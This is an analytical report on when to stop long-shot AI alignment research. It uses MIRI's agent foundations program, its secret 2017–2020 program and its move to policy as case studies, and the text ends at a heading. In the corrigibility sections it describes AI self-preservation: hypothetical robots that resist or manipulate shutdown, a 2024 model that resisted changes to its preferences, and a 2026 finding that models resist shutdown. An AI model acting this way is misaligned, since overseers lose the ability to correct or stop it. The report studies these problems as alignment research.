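On October 22, 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that gives career advice, published Rob Wiblin's suggestions for AI lab staff whose projects may have been overtaken by events. He advises them to reassess whether their current project is their best opportunity to delay recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, or to keep it from going badly, and to move immediately if it isn't. This is the usual comparison between a project and the best other use of the researcher's effort, but with a narrower goal and much less time to act.

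Other forecasters shortened their timelines soon afterwards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved his median forecast for an AI system that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. The group's forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

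A forecast of an earlier deadline can justify stopping a program even if its researchers have made no mistakes. Suppose a funder who gave the deadline a 10% chance of arriving each year now sees an additional chance that it arrives almost at once. If that additional chance is more than about a third, a new program with a 20% chance of success is no longer worth starting. If the program has already gone 50 researcher-years without success, an additional chance of 16% is enough to justify stopping it. MIRI's leaders cited a lack of time as early as 2020, when most forecasts put the deadline much later.

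The deadline for an alignment result is the point of no return, after which human decisions can't change the outcome. Zvi separates this from the automation of AI research and from other events that people call by the same name. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and considers passing the point of no return that year a realistic possibility, though unlikely. If "unlikely" means about 10%, the stopping point in the example moves from 91 researcher-years to 67, a much smaller change than the headlines suggest. A funder who expects the point of no return to follow within months of automated AI research should make a larger change. Lifland is closer to that view, and worries that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months.

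The alternatives may not have enough time either. Zvi writes that a plan that assumes more time than this is not a good plan, but he also says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027. If he is right, most other alignment research would fail in that case too. The short forecast then lowers the value of both the program and the alternative, so the choice between them should depend mainly on what happens if there is more time. The main exception is work that could create more time, which supports Wiblin's advice to look for ways to delay recursive self-improvement.

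Zvi argues that a plan is also bad if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. He thinks some people are overreacting, and that many of the recent changes in forecasts are updates people should have made months earlier. Forecasts that moved three years in a few weeks could move back, perhaps because companies or governments decide to slow down. A funder who closes a team after every bad forecast will have to pay to rebuild it repeatedly. Early in 2025, people gave similar advice to stop long projects, and a team that ignored it would have had time to finish an 18-month project.

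Faster AI could even help a theory program by shortening the time needed to put a result to use. In the example, with a 10% yearly chance of the deadline, cutting that time from five years to one would move the stopping point from 91 researcher-years to about 183. But if the same AI systems could finish the theory themselves, human work on it now would matter only if they failed or finished too late. Researchers might then do better to write down the problem precisely and pause.

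Paul Christiano accepts forecasts of short timelines and still works on a long shot. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he predicts much faster gains within the next year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research the way it already has mathematics. He thinks building AI as fast and easily as possible would carry about a 50% chance of an AI takeover. Yet his main job is leading the Alignment Research Center, which Wiblin describes as working on "a theoretical backup plan" in case today's methods completely fail. Christiano also thinks the world should probably slow down now, and a slowdown would give that work more time.

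## MIRI's agent foundations program, 2013 to 2024: problems and results

MIRI's agent foundations program is a useful case because its researchers published their problems early and many of their results later. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) presented a plan by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein with six supporting papers, some of which built on work from 2013. MIRI renamed the plan "agent foundations" in July 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda about machine learning. In 2017 MIRI began a separate set of projects, which Soares said in 2020 had largely failed. Agent foundations continued until MIRI closed the team in 2024.

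### What success would have looked like

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) doubted that testing alone could show that a smarter-than-human system was safe. They cited an experiment in which a search algorithm, tasked with designing an oscillator (a circuit that produces a repeating signal), instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would never have found that trick in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant.

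MIRI's researchers wanted what they called a formal understanding of an AI system. They wanted to be able to state exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and explain why this particular system can be expected to solve it. The explanation had to wait until such systems existed, so the program worked on stating the problem.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because chess moves don't follow necessarily from one another as the steps of a calculation do. Shannon answered this in 1950 by describing ideal play as a search through a tree of moves and replies. Nobody can build the whole tree, but programmers can justify their shortcuts as approximations to it.

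MIRI set no date for solving the problems in its agent foundations agenda. Its researchers expected the work to help whether smarter-than-human AI arrived in ten years or a hundred, and they chose problems on which people could make progress immediately. They didn't define a measure of success either. For example, in the agenda they ask for a "satisfactory" way to assign starting probabilities to logical statements, and then write that it isn't clear which properties would be desirable. A funder could recognize an impressive answer to one of these questions, but couldn't tell whether the program was on schedule.

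MIRI also argued in the agenda that some of this work can't safely be left until AI can do it, because an AI system with reasons to deceive its programmers is a poor choice to design the methods for preventing that deception.

### Reasoning under logical uncertainty

Soares and Fallenstein used the term "logical uncertainty" for the uncertainty that remains when a person knows how something works but would need too long to work out what it will do. For example, a person could know the exact design of a Rube Goldberg machine inside a box with one chute at the top and two at the bottom, and still not know which bottom chute a ball dropped into the top will come out of.

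Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. That fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. A conclusion must be at least as probable as whatever implies it, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 without calculating anything.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. Each logical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Each day, prices can change and a theorem prover may announce new theorems. The traders are computer programs that see the prices and decide what to buy and sell.

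The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader can exploit the market. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not, judged by the outcomes consistent with the theorems announced so far. A trader is efficient if it computes its trades for day n in time polynomial in n.

This requirement implies that every price must eventually settle. If the price of a share kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share at each low and selling it at each high, earning at least 20 cents every time with never more than one share at risk. Similar arguments show that if a fast program can write out a list of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1, however long the proofs are. If no efficient method can predict distant digits of pi, the probability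 assigned to such a digit being a 7 approaches 10%.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a computable method can meet the criterion. Their algorithm lists every efficient trader, caps each one's losses, and combines them into one trader that gives less weight to those further down the list. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined one could too. Each day the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, and its total gain stays bounded.

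Such prices always exist because traders must respond to prices gradually. For example, the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents" is true and worth buying at any price below 50 cents, but false and worth selling at 50 cents or more. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would be stable. A trader that switches gradually must do neither at some price in between.

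"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that writers on the subject have wanted from a good reasoner, and Garrabrant and colleagues claim that their algorithm has the first 12. They designed it for only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that the other ten follow. The thirteenth, growing certain of a general law as confirming examples accumulate, is incompatible with some of those 12. The algorithm fails on efficiency and on choosing what to think about, and they call the last two cases unclear. These are their own assessments, and they concede that readers may disagree about properties that hold only in the limit. But several of the properties were proposed by philosophers and statisticians in the 1950s and 1960s, so they didn't invent the list to fit the result. Deriving ten such properties from one criterion is a substantial theoretical achievement.

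The algorithm is useless as software because it finds patterns by running through all possible efficient programs, and "Logical Induction" states that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". The paper also proves that no computable rule can predict how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of each provable statement. Such a rule could be used to decide whether any given statement is provable, which is impossible. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a market meets the criterion, so the criterion guarantees nothing about any particular day.

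Garrabrant and colleagues defended logical induction by comparing it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction. Nobody can compute Solomonoff's method, but its idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is common in machine learning. They also suggested testing whether a system restricted to a limited domain and very fast traders, with prices approximated by standard methods, would learn to respect logical patterns. Nobody had tried this experiment when they published. It didn't require smarter-than-human AI, so a funder who wanted a milestone could have asked for it.

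### Decision theory

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $3 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose an AI system plays against an exact copy of itself. If it treats the copy's choice as fixed, defecting always earns a dollar more. But the copy will make the same choice as the system, so the system gets $2 if it cooperates and $1 if it defects.

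This observation is hard to turn into a general method. A deterministic program will take only one action, so to compare its options it has to work out what would happen if it took an action that it won't in fact take. Soares and Fallenstein ask what else should change in that case. The other player might run the same algorithm in a different programming language, or behave the same way only 98% of the time.

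The program's best early result came from a 2014 paper by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, about players that can read each other's source code. One such player cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two of these players cooperate with each other, rather than each waiting forever for the other to commit. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the statement "both cooperate" is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself, so the proof exists. Neither player can be cheated by a defector. The researchers wrote working versions in the programming language Haskell.

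This solved a clean special case but didn't give a general account of what would follow if an algorithm chose differently. Two years later, Garrabrant and colleagues still listed a version of that question among their open problems. They had hoped logical inductors would give sensible answers about what would follow from a false mathematical statement, but had no guarantee of this.

### Trust between an agent and its successors

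Suppose an AI system is about to replace itself with a smarter version and needs to confirm that the new one will behave well. It can't check every action the successor would take, because if it could predict them all, the successor wouldn't be smarter. It has to rely on a general argument, such as that the successor takes only actions it can prove safe, and that its proofs are as trustworthy as the original system's.

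Löb's theorem, which made cooperation possible between the two players, causes a problem here. If the system accepts that everything provable in its own logic is true, it can prove any statement, including that a disastrous plan is safe. Soares and Fallenstein called this the Löbian obstacle.

"Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" (2013) gave partial solutions, in simplified logical models, to the problem of how an agent can trust its successors. Logical induction later added a weaker kind of trust, since a logical inductor learns to rely on its future beliefs more than its current ones. This covers only a reasoner's trust in its later self. Neither result provides trust in a successor with a different and better design, which is a harder problem.

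### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

The researchers studied corrigibility, or openness to correction, through the example of a shutdown button. The AI system should do its job, shut down if someone presses the button, and have no incentive to cause or prevent the press. It should also build the same button into any systems it makes.

*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes why the obvious designs for a shutdown button fail. If a robot expects 10 points for continuing its task and 3 for shutting down, it will try to stop anyone from pressing the button. Its designer might add 7 points for shutting down, so that the robot is indifferent. But if a setback then reduces the points it expects from its task to 6, shutting down is still worth 10, and the robot has a reason to frighten its operator into pressing the button.

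Some cleverer repairs in effect make the robot plan as if nobody could ever press the button. Such a robot has an incentive to ensure that any setback would frighten its operator into pressing the button. Because it treats a press as impossible, it then concludes that the setback can't happen either.

The 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, examined designs of this kind and found none that met all its requirements. MIRI then held workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist, but nobody found a really good idea. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think these attempts exhausted the subject, since the world has put far less effort into it than into string theory. They also regret presenting it as a problem about shutdown, and now see it as a problem about any AI that has to learn its preferences from people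 without manipulating them or disabling the learning process.

These failures taught the researchers which repairs go wrong and how. Soares and Fallenstein also predicted in 2014 that agents would by default have incentives to preserve their own preferences. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus resisted an attempt to change its preferences. The prediction was right, but it didn't depend on the program's mathematics, and earlier writers had made it too.

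### New frameworks after 2016

In July 2016, 19 months after MIRI published the agenda, its *New paper* (2016) reported substantial progress on it and promised news of a breakthrough, presumably logical induction. It also announced that about half of MIRI's research time would move to the second agenda. In early 2017 MIRI shifted much of its attention again, to the undisclosed projects. Agent foundations therefore had MIRI's full attention for less time than the program's dates suggest.

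The team's later work mostly reorganized the problems. In *Embedded Agency* (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argued that the original problems share a cause. Standard theories describe an agent that stands outside its world, like a person playing a video game, but a real AI system is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world. They grouped the problems under decision theory, models of the world, trust in successors, and the newer problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working against it.

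The agenda had already given an example of the difficulty with models of the world. Suppose an AI system's goal is to make diamond, which its designers define by the arrangement of atoms. If the system comes to describe the world in terms of quantum physics, it needs a way to find the atoms in its new description. Neither the agenda nor *Embedded Agency* gives a method for doing this.

Two mathematical frameworks followed, which MIRI named as its most interesting public work of 2020. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames represent a situation as a table, with a row for each thing the agent might do, a column for each thing its environment might do, and the resulting world in each cell. The same situation can have many tables. For example, a driver and car can be one agent facing the road, or the driver alone can be an agent facing the car and the road. Researchers can use the framework to study how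 these tables relate and when one agent is part of another.

Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with agents whose hypotheses don't include the truth. An ordinary Bayesian agent spreads its belief over complete descriptions of its environment, but an agent smaller than the world may have no complete description that is correct. Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions, so an agent can believe that every second digit of a sequence is zero and have no opinion about the others. The agent then picks the plan whose worst expected result across the set is best.

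MIRI said that infra-Bayesianism seemed applicable to decision theory, to agents reasoning about themselves, and to combining probability with logic, which was a claim about the framework's promise. A framework is harder to judge than an answer, because a good one can take many years to prove useful and even a bad one can lead to correct theorems.

### A ledger of the results

| Problem | Proved | Only clarified | Still open | Use in building or testing AI |
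|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | A computable reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit, with ten other desirable properties | What good reasoning looks like before a proof arrives | An efficient version, and one that chooses what to think about | None known |
| Decision theory | Cooperation between players that read each other's code | Why an agent shouldn't treat its copy's choice as fixed | What would follow if an algorithm chose differently | None known beyond toy programs |
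| Trust in successors | Partial solutions in simple logical models, and a reasoner's trust in its own later beliefs | Why general trust in one's own logic leads to contradiction | Trust in a smarter system of a different design | None known |
| Corrigibility | Flaws in particular designs | What a shutdown button requires of an agent | A design that meets every requirement | A 2026 shutdown test cites the 2015 paper |
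| Agents inside their world | Theorems within Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism | How the original puzzles are related | Goals that survive a change in the agent's model of the world | None known |

AI companies don't publish everything they use, so some may use the program's results without disclosing it. Even if none do, that isn't strong evidence against the program on its own terms, because Soares and Fallenstein never promised early use.

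A more serious gap is that the agenda didn't list the results a finished theory would need. In the earlier example of the four mathematicians, a funder could count the remaining lemmas. The agenda gives no way to tell whether logical induction was one of a dozen necessary steps toward aligned AI or a fine theorem that aligned AI didn't require.

### New interest in corrigibility

Other researchers have returned to the shutdown problem since MIRI closed the team. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed dropping the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. His agent would have preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between running longer and shutting down sooner. It would then have no reason to give anything up to change when it shuts down. He and his colleagues have trained simple agents to behave this way.

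Critics doubt that a capable agent would keep such gaps in its preferences, because an agent with inconsistent preferences can be led through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Defenders answer that the best-known version of this argument assumes the agent can rank all its options. The disagreement is about whether training can produce gaps that last as the agent becomes more capable, and experiments on small agents can't settle that.

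*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to construct goals that accept updates. The paper warns that a corrigible system would also accept changes that serve a few private interests, so it matters who is allowed to make them. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was MIRI's largest funder in 2020 and helped pay for this work on the same problem outside MIRI. The Cooperative AI Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures supported *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026).

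Researchers can now test real systems as well. A 2026 paper by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish reported that unfinished tasks lead some of the most advanced language models to resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026) presents a way to turn any record of an AI system's actions into a shutdown test, and cites both their paper and the 2015 paper. The citation shows that the program's question reached people who test models, but not that they needed any of its theorems. A handful of papers also can't show how widely interest has spread.

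Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful than some of these researchers. In *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, another page on the book's website, they call corrigibility important in the long run but say it doesn't seem like a realistic possibility today. They think AI companies are unlikely to produce corrigible behavior that would survive the transition to superintelligence.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposes training an AI with corrigibility as its only goal, which he thinks might work. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, earlier designs tried to combine corrigibility with a useful goal such as curing cancer, which gave the AI reasons to resist correction. An AI trained Harms's way would have no other goal to defend against its operators, but the plan works only if training gets that one goal right, or close enough that the AI helps people fix what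 is wrong with it.

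## MIRI ends its undisclosed research, 2017 to 2020

In early 2017 MIRI began a second research program alongside agent foundations, and it has published very little about what the researchers on it tried. The program began soon after MIRI's senior staff came to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, might arrive sooner than they had assumed. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives several reasons, including AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that overtook the best human Go players without any great conceptual advance. The researchers didn't agree on a date, but on average they now considered AGI before 2035 moderately more likely.

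MIRI planned to spend 2017 on new and very preliminary ideas and to keep that work private at least until late in the year. In the fall it would decide how much more effort to put into the work. It had set a date for a review but no condition that the projects had to meet. By December it was expanding. MIRI (2017) told donors that it wanted to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers, and warned in a footnote that most things people try in an experiment don't work.

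### What the researchers were looking for

Developers train nearly all modern AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to reduce its errors. They don't need to understand how the finished network works. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, compared this to evolution. Natural selection favored genes that spread, but it produced people who want things that merely went along with spreading genes, and who now use birth control. Gradient descent might likewise produce a system whose goals differ from the ones its developers trained it to pursue.

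MIRI wanted a replacement for gradient descent that would be as widely applicable but designed from the start to let people see what a system was doing and aim it. It didn't have to match existing methods in speed or cost. The researchers also looked for parts of thinking they could make transparent without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI. They built software to experiment with alignment problems that nobody had yet implemented in code. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a language that rejects many kinds of inconsistent programs before they run.

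Even if the research had succeeded completely, AI companies would have had to adopt the results. MIRI had written in December 2017 that developers who built most kinds of AGI probably couldn't then align them without delays of several years. Its plan therefore depended on steering the leading developers toward designs that were easier to align. Soares called the work "blue sky" research and guessed that most outsiders would find it of no practical interest.

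Soares measured progress by what MIRI called deconfusion, or becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity. At ten he was baffled that infinity plus eight is still infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 would have been, but by twenty he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians worked out. By this measure, logical induction was a success even though no engineer used it. He admitted that, for the moment, people had to judge such progress mostly by abstract argument rather than working demonstrations.

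### Why MIRI kept the work private

In the same post, Soares announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release them, usually because of an expected benefit to safety. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), MIRI was the first prominent AI research organization to stop publishing all of its findings.

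MIRI kept this research private partly because a good theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares illustrated the uncertainty with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper bound for every calculation, so the user knows how large the error could be. It doesn't make computers faster, and publishing a discovery like that would be harmless. Probability theory can't recognize a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to how people discovered modern machine learning. Soares couldn't tell in advance whether MIRI's ideas would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

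He also thought that expecting to publish made researchers worse at their work. Many of them avoided ideas whose risks they hadn't yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep everything secret. Secrecy would also save them the time they spent explaining half-formed ideas to people who, in his experience, usually misunderstood them.

The worry that publishing would help AI developers is strongest if AGI is far away. Soares acknowledged that if AGI is close, a new theory has little time to change how companies build AI, but he didn't want a policy that would be safe only in that case. Two years later he gave up on the program, partly because he thought time was short. Someone unsure when AGI will arrive could hold both positions, but the more likely MIRI thought it was to arrive soon, the less reason it had to worry about publishing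 what it had learned.

The policy allowed exceptions. Evan Hubinger explained in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* (2019) that he and MIRI had agreed to keep his research on machine learning systems public. In a comment on his post, someone at MIRI, apparently Soares, wrote that a program should be public if everyone working on it thought it obviously should be.

### Three years of self-assessment

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die soon, and that some of them hoped it might eventually open ways to attack every basic alignment problem. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), published a few days later, described the institute as "very excited" about the new work. Soares also reported that while working on it he had found a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which is about an agent's trust in its successors. He promised a paper "soon. Or,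 at least, eventually." The paper would have given outsiders something to check, but it isn't among the public work MIRI listed in its 2020 update.

In December 2019, Soares told donors in a post by MIRI (2019) that he felt less confused each week than the week before. For example, he said the researchers had noticed that order theory, a branch of mathematics about ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. But he had expected more exciting results by then, and he was disappointed by how much time had gone into repairing his own frameworks instead. He expected such results "reasonably soon", but didn't describe them or give a date. MIRI planned to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

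A year later MIRI said in its newsletter that it had made less concrete progress than it expected and was scaling the work back. Its spending had more than tripled in the meantime, according to its yearly reports and a fundraising post (MIRI, 2018). The figures below cover the whole institute, including agent foundations.

| Year | Spending | Research staff | What the leaders thought of the new program |
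|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1 million | 11 at the end of the year | Exploratory, with most attempts likely to fail |
| 2018 | $3.5 million | 13 in November | Very excited |
| 2019 | About $6 million | 19 in December | Steady progress, disappointing concrete results |
| 2020 | Just over $7.4 million | 20 expected from February | Largely failed |

Based on these staff numbers, MIRI spent roughly 60 researcher-years on all its research from 2017 to 2020, and only part of that went to the undisclosed program. In the invented example earlier in this report, 60 researcher-years without a breakthrough lower the chance that an approach is sound from 20% to about 16%. The lack of success after so little work is therefore weak evidence that the theory was wrong. The stronger evidence was that, as with a missing lemma, Soares hadn't got the intermediate results he had expected. But only MIRI knew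 which results those were, so nobody else could judge how strong this evidence was.

### What the decision rested on

In his December 2020 statement, Soares defined failure as the program's leaders losing hope, so the theory could still be right. He left open whether poor execution, a flawed theory or a hard domain was to blame. If the domain was hard, switching to another approach might not help much, since it could run into the same difficulty.

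Soares could still decide because of the deadline. He argued that if alignment work is going slowly enough, the researchers are better off giving up and moving to projects with a real chance of affecting the first AGI systems. This holds whatever made the work slow, as long as nobody can easily speed it up. The decision therefore rests on lack of time and the opportunity cost of the leaders' attention, not on any finding about the theory. But Soares called the slow pace only "part of the reason" they had lost hope, and he didn't explain the rest.

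In MIRI's published account, its leaders changed their view of how fast they were working. MIRI didn't claim that its estimate of when AGI would arrive had moved during 2020. The leaders could reasonably have learned about their own speed from three years of work, but their decision is hard to check because MIRI didn't say how fast the work was going, how much of it remained or how much time was left before AGI.

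The argument also depends on having something better to switch to, and MIRI had nothing ready. Its leaders expected their next plan to look unlike the approaches that were popular elsewhere. Continuing the program until they found a better idea would have required the same few people to do both jobs. MIRI described its funding as good and skipped its usual winter fundraiser, but it was short of time from researchers who could invent a new approach. Soares thought they would do more good searching for one than trying to rescue the existing program. That seems right if he judged the program's odds correctly, though outsiders have only his word for them.

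MIRI's leaders probably had better evidence than they published. During the pandemic, many of the researchers lived and worked together in quarantine groups in the countryside. MIRI reported that this brought shorter feedback cycles and more experiments on the questions that mattered most, and it called the move away from the 2017 program the biggest resulting change of direction. It didn't describe the experiments, so another group that wanted to replace gradient descent would have learned from MIRI that the attempt was slow, but not which designs had failed or where.

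### The staff and the rescue attempts

In 2018, MIRI said that the new program could use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas agent foundations needed an unusual kind of mathematician. This made the new program easier to grow and harder to wind down. Some of the people who left in 2020 did so because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them, though MIRI didn't say how many. Its budget for 2021 was between $6 million and $7.5 million, about the same as the year before.

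Others stayed, hoping to find and correct mistakes in how MIRI had approached the research. Letting them try was a way to find out whether poor execution had been the cause, and it took few resources as long as the leaders weren't needed for it. However, MIRI announced no date or result that would end this effort. A third group moved to different experiments. The leaders were also considering whether to support several unrelated approaches at once, commit to a new one, or use parts of the old theory in later plans.

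### What secrecy did to feedback

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in 2018 that MIRI's nondisclosure policy would at least be useful for generating data about its consequences. It produced little such data. After leaving MIRI in 2024, Abram Demski wrote that secret research lacks the feedback loops of public research. He had the impression that this slows the work significantly, but noted that some people at MIRI disagreed.

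Soares had taken the opposite view in 2018, predicting a "significant net speed-up" from secrecy even though he expected substantial drawbacks. These included fewer useful criticisms from visitors and researchers elsewhere, and more difficulty recruiting and attracting funding.

Both men were relying on impressions, and they may have been describing different parts of research. The reports from the closed retreats show that people had more ideas when they felt free to have them, but not that they discovered sooner which ideas were wrong, which is where outside critics are most useful. MIRI did have internal checks. Soares told prospective staff that they would get clear feedback, such as whether their code passed Haskell's checks or whether they had a proof. Those checks can show that a design is internally consistent, but not that it would help align a powerful AI system.

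The discussion of the 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, under the title *On MIRI's new research directions*, shows some of the feedback MIRI gave up. One reader argued that any system able to recognize cats will be very complicated whatever its foundations, and couldn't see what a design for transparency would amount to. MIRI may have had a good answer to this obvious objection, but it couldn't give one in public without revealing the work. Another reader, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited goals, feared rediscovering what MIRI already knew.

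Secrecy probably wasn't the main cause of the failure. MIRI's agent foundations research was much more open, and MIRI eventually ended that too because it expected results to come too late. Publishing would also have attracted few qualified critics, since hardly anyone was working on alternatives to gradient descent for the sake of alignment. Secrecy may have done more harm to the decision about when to stop, because nobody outside MIRI could tell its leaders that they were waiting too long or giving up too early.

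MIRI could have reduced this problem without revealing any ideas by publishing predictions and scores for its private research. It did this for its public research. In March 2017 Soares predicted how much progress each area would make that year, on a scale from 1 to 5, and MIRI later published the scores. He predicted a 1 for research on trust in successors, for example, and it scored a 4. The same reports contain no scores for the private program. MIRI would have been grading its own work, but donors could have seen by the end of 2018 whether the program was producing the results MIRI's leaders expected.

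## MIRI closes the agent foundations team and turns to policy, 2021 to 2026

After MIRI's leaders gave up on the undisclosed program in December 2020, they spent two years looking for a new plan while supporting both of MIRI's research programs on a smaller scale. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it. MIRI also helped set up an office for other AI safety groups, debated with researchers elsewhere, and wrote long explanations of its views. Its spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022, its lowest from 2019 to 2023, according to its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024).

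The search didn't turn up a research plan that the leaders believed in. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no way out "through hard work alone", and that people could only hope for a miracle and prepare to use it. In October 2023 Soares handed the top job to Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer. Soares wrote in MIRI's announcement that morale had been low in recent years and that he hadn't seen many hopeful paths, although this had changed somewhat over the previous year. MIRI also hired Lisa Thiergart to manage its research staff and projects.

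### The January 2024 strategy update

In January 2024 Bourgon published a new strategy with three objectives. MIRI would seek an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. It would explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly in support of that goal, and it would continue some research. Bourgon expected policy and communications to take priority over the research.

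He gave two reasons for the shift. Until recently, MIRI had placed much more hope in alignment research than in a halt, because governments would find a halt so hard to agree on and enforce. It had since become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that developers could build catastrophically dangerous AGI with few or no new algorithms.

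Meanwhile, MIRI grew more hopeful about public communication. In March 2023 *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and MIRI thought the public's reactions were pretty reasonable. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI, which Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

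This was good evidence that people would listen, but weak evidence that any government would agree to a halt. Bourgon wrote that such policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. MIRI was replacing one long shot with another, which is still reasonable if the new one is more likely to succeed. In 2020 the leaders had nothing better to switch to, but by 2024 they thought policy work was better.

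Bourgon also reported a fall 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers. Their median forecast was that AGI was 9 years away. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one researcher who answered 52. If AI developers needed five years to put a theoretical result to use, as in the earlier example, a nine-year forecast would leave only four years to find it.

Even so, the forecast alone can't justify closing a small team. An even chance of AGI within nine years is about a 7% chance each year. At that rate, the stopping point in the invented example would be about 123 researcher-years, which a team of five would take almost 25 years to reach. MIRI's leaders must have thought the theory's odds were worse than in the example, the alternative was better, or both.

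Yudkowsky and Soares had a further reason, which Bourgon mentioned only in a footnote. They believed that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their current level of cognitive ability. They wanted humanity to enhance its intelligence first, for example by running copies of human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Unlike a lack of time, this objection would remain even if governments stopped AI development for decades. Others at MIRI were more hopeful.

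### The dissent in the footnotes

Another footnote contains a dissent signed "Lisa", almost certainly Thiergart, since she is the only Lisa whom Bourgon thanks for comments on the post. She agreed that MIRI could help with a short-term push for regulation. But she thought MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term was research, and she wanted it to keep a substantial focus there and hire more people to run experiments.

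Thiergart wanted more of MIRI's research to support regulation, including work on safety standards and theoretical frameworks that drew on the agent foundations team's experience. She thought government scientists, regulators and decision makers at AI companies lacked strong technical arguments about the risks, and considered this a more serious gap than a shortage of philosophical arguments for the public. She also expected more from persuading AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from major regulation in the next one to three years.

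Her case is strongest on staffing. MIRI had spent ten years gathering people who were good at unusual research, but it would have to recruit most of a communications team. Her case is weaker as a defense of agent foundations, because a mathematician who studies how an agent can trust its successors isn't necessarily good at writing safety standards.

Readers of the update also questioned MIRI's pessimism. One estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever come up with an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and thought a solution within ten years was still possible. Another, who had argued with MIRI about strategy since 2011, thought MIRI had once been overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly and was probably now overconfident about how hard the problem was. That reader put the chance of catastrophe from failed alignment at about 50% and thought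 the overall risk more than justified a pause, so a person could support MIRI's new policy goal without sharing its view of the research.

### The team leaves

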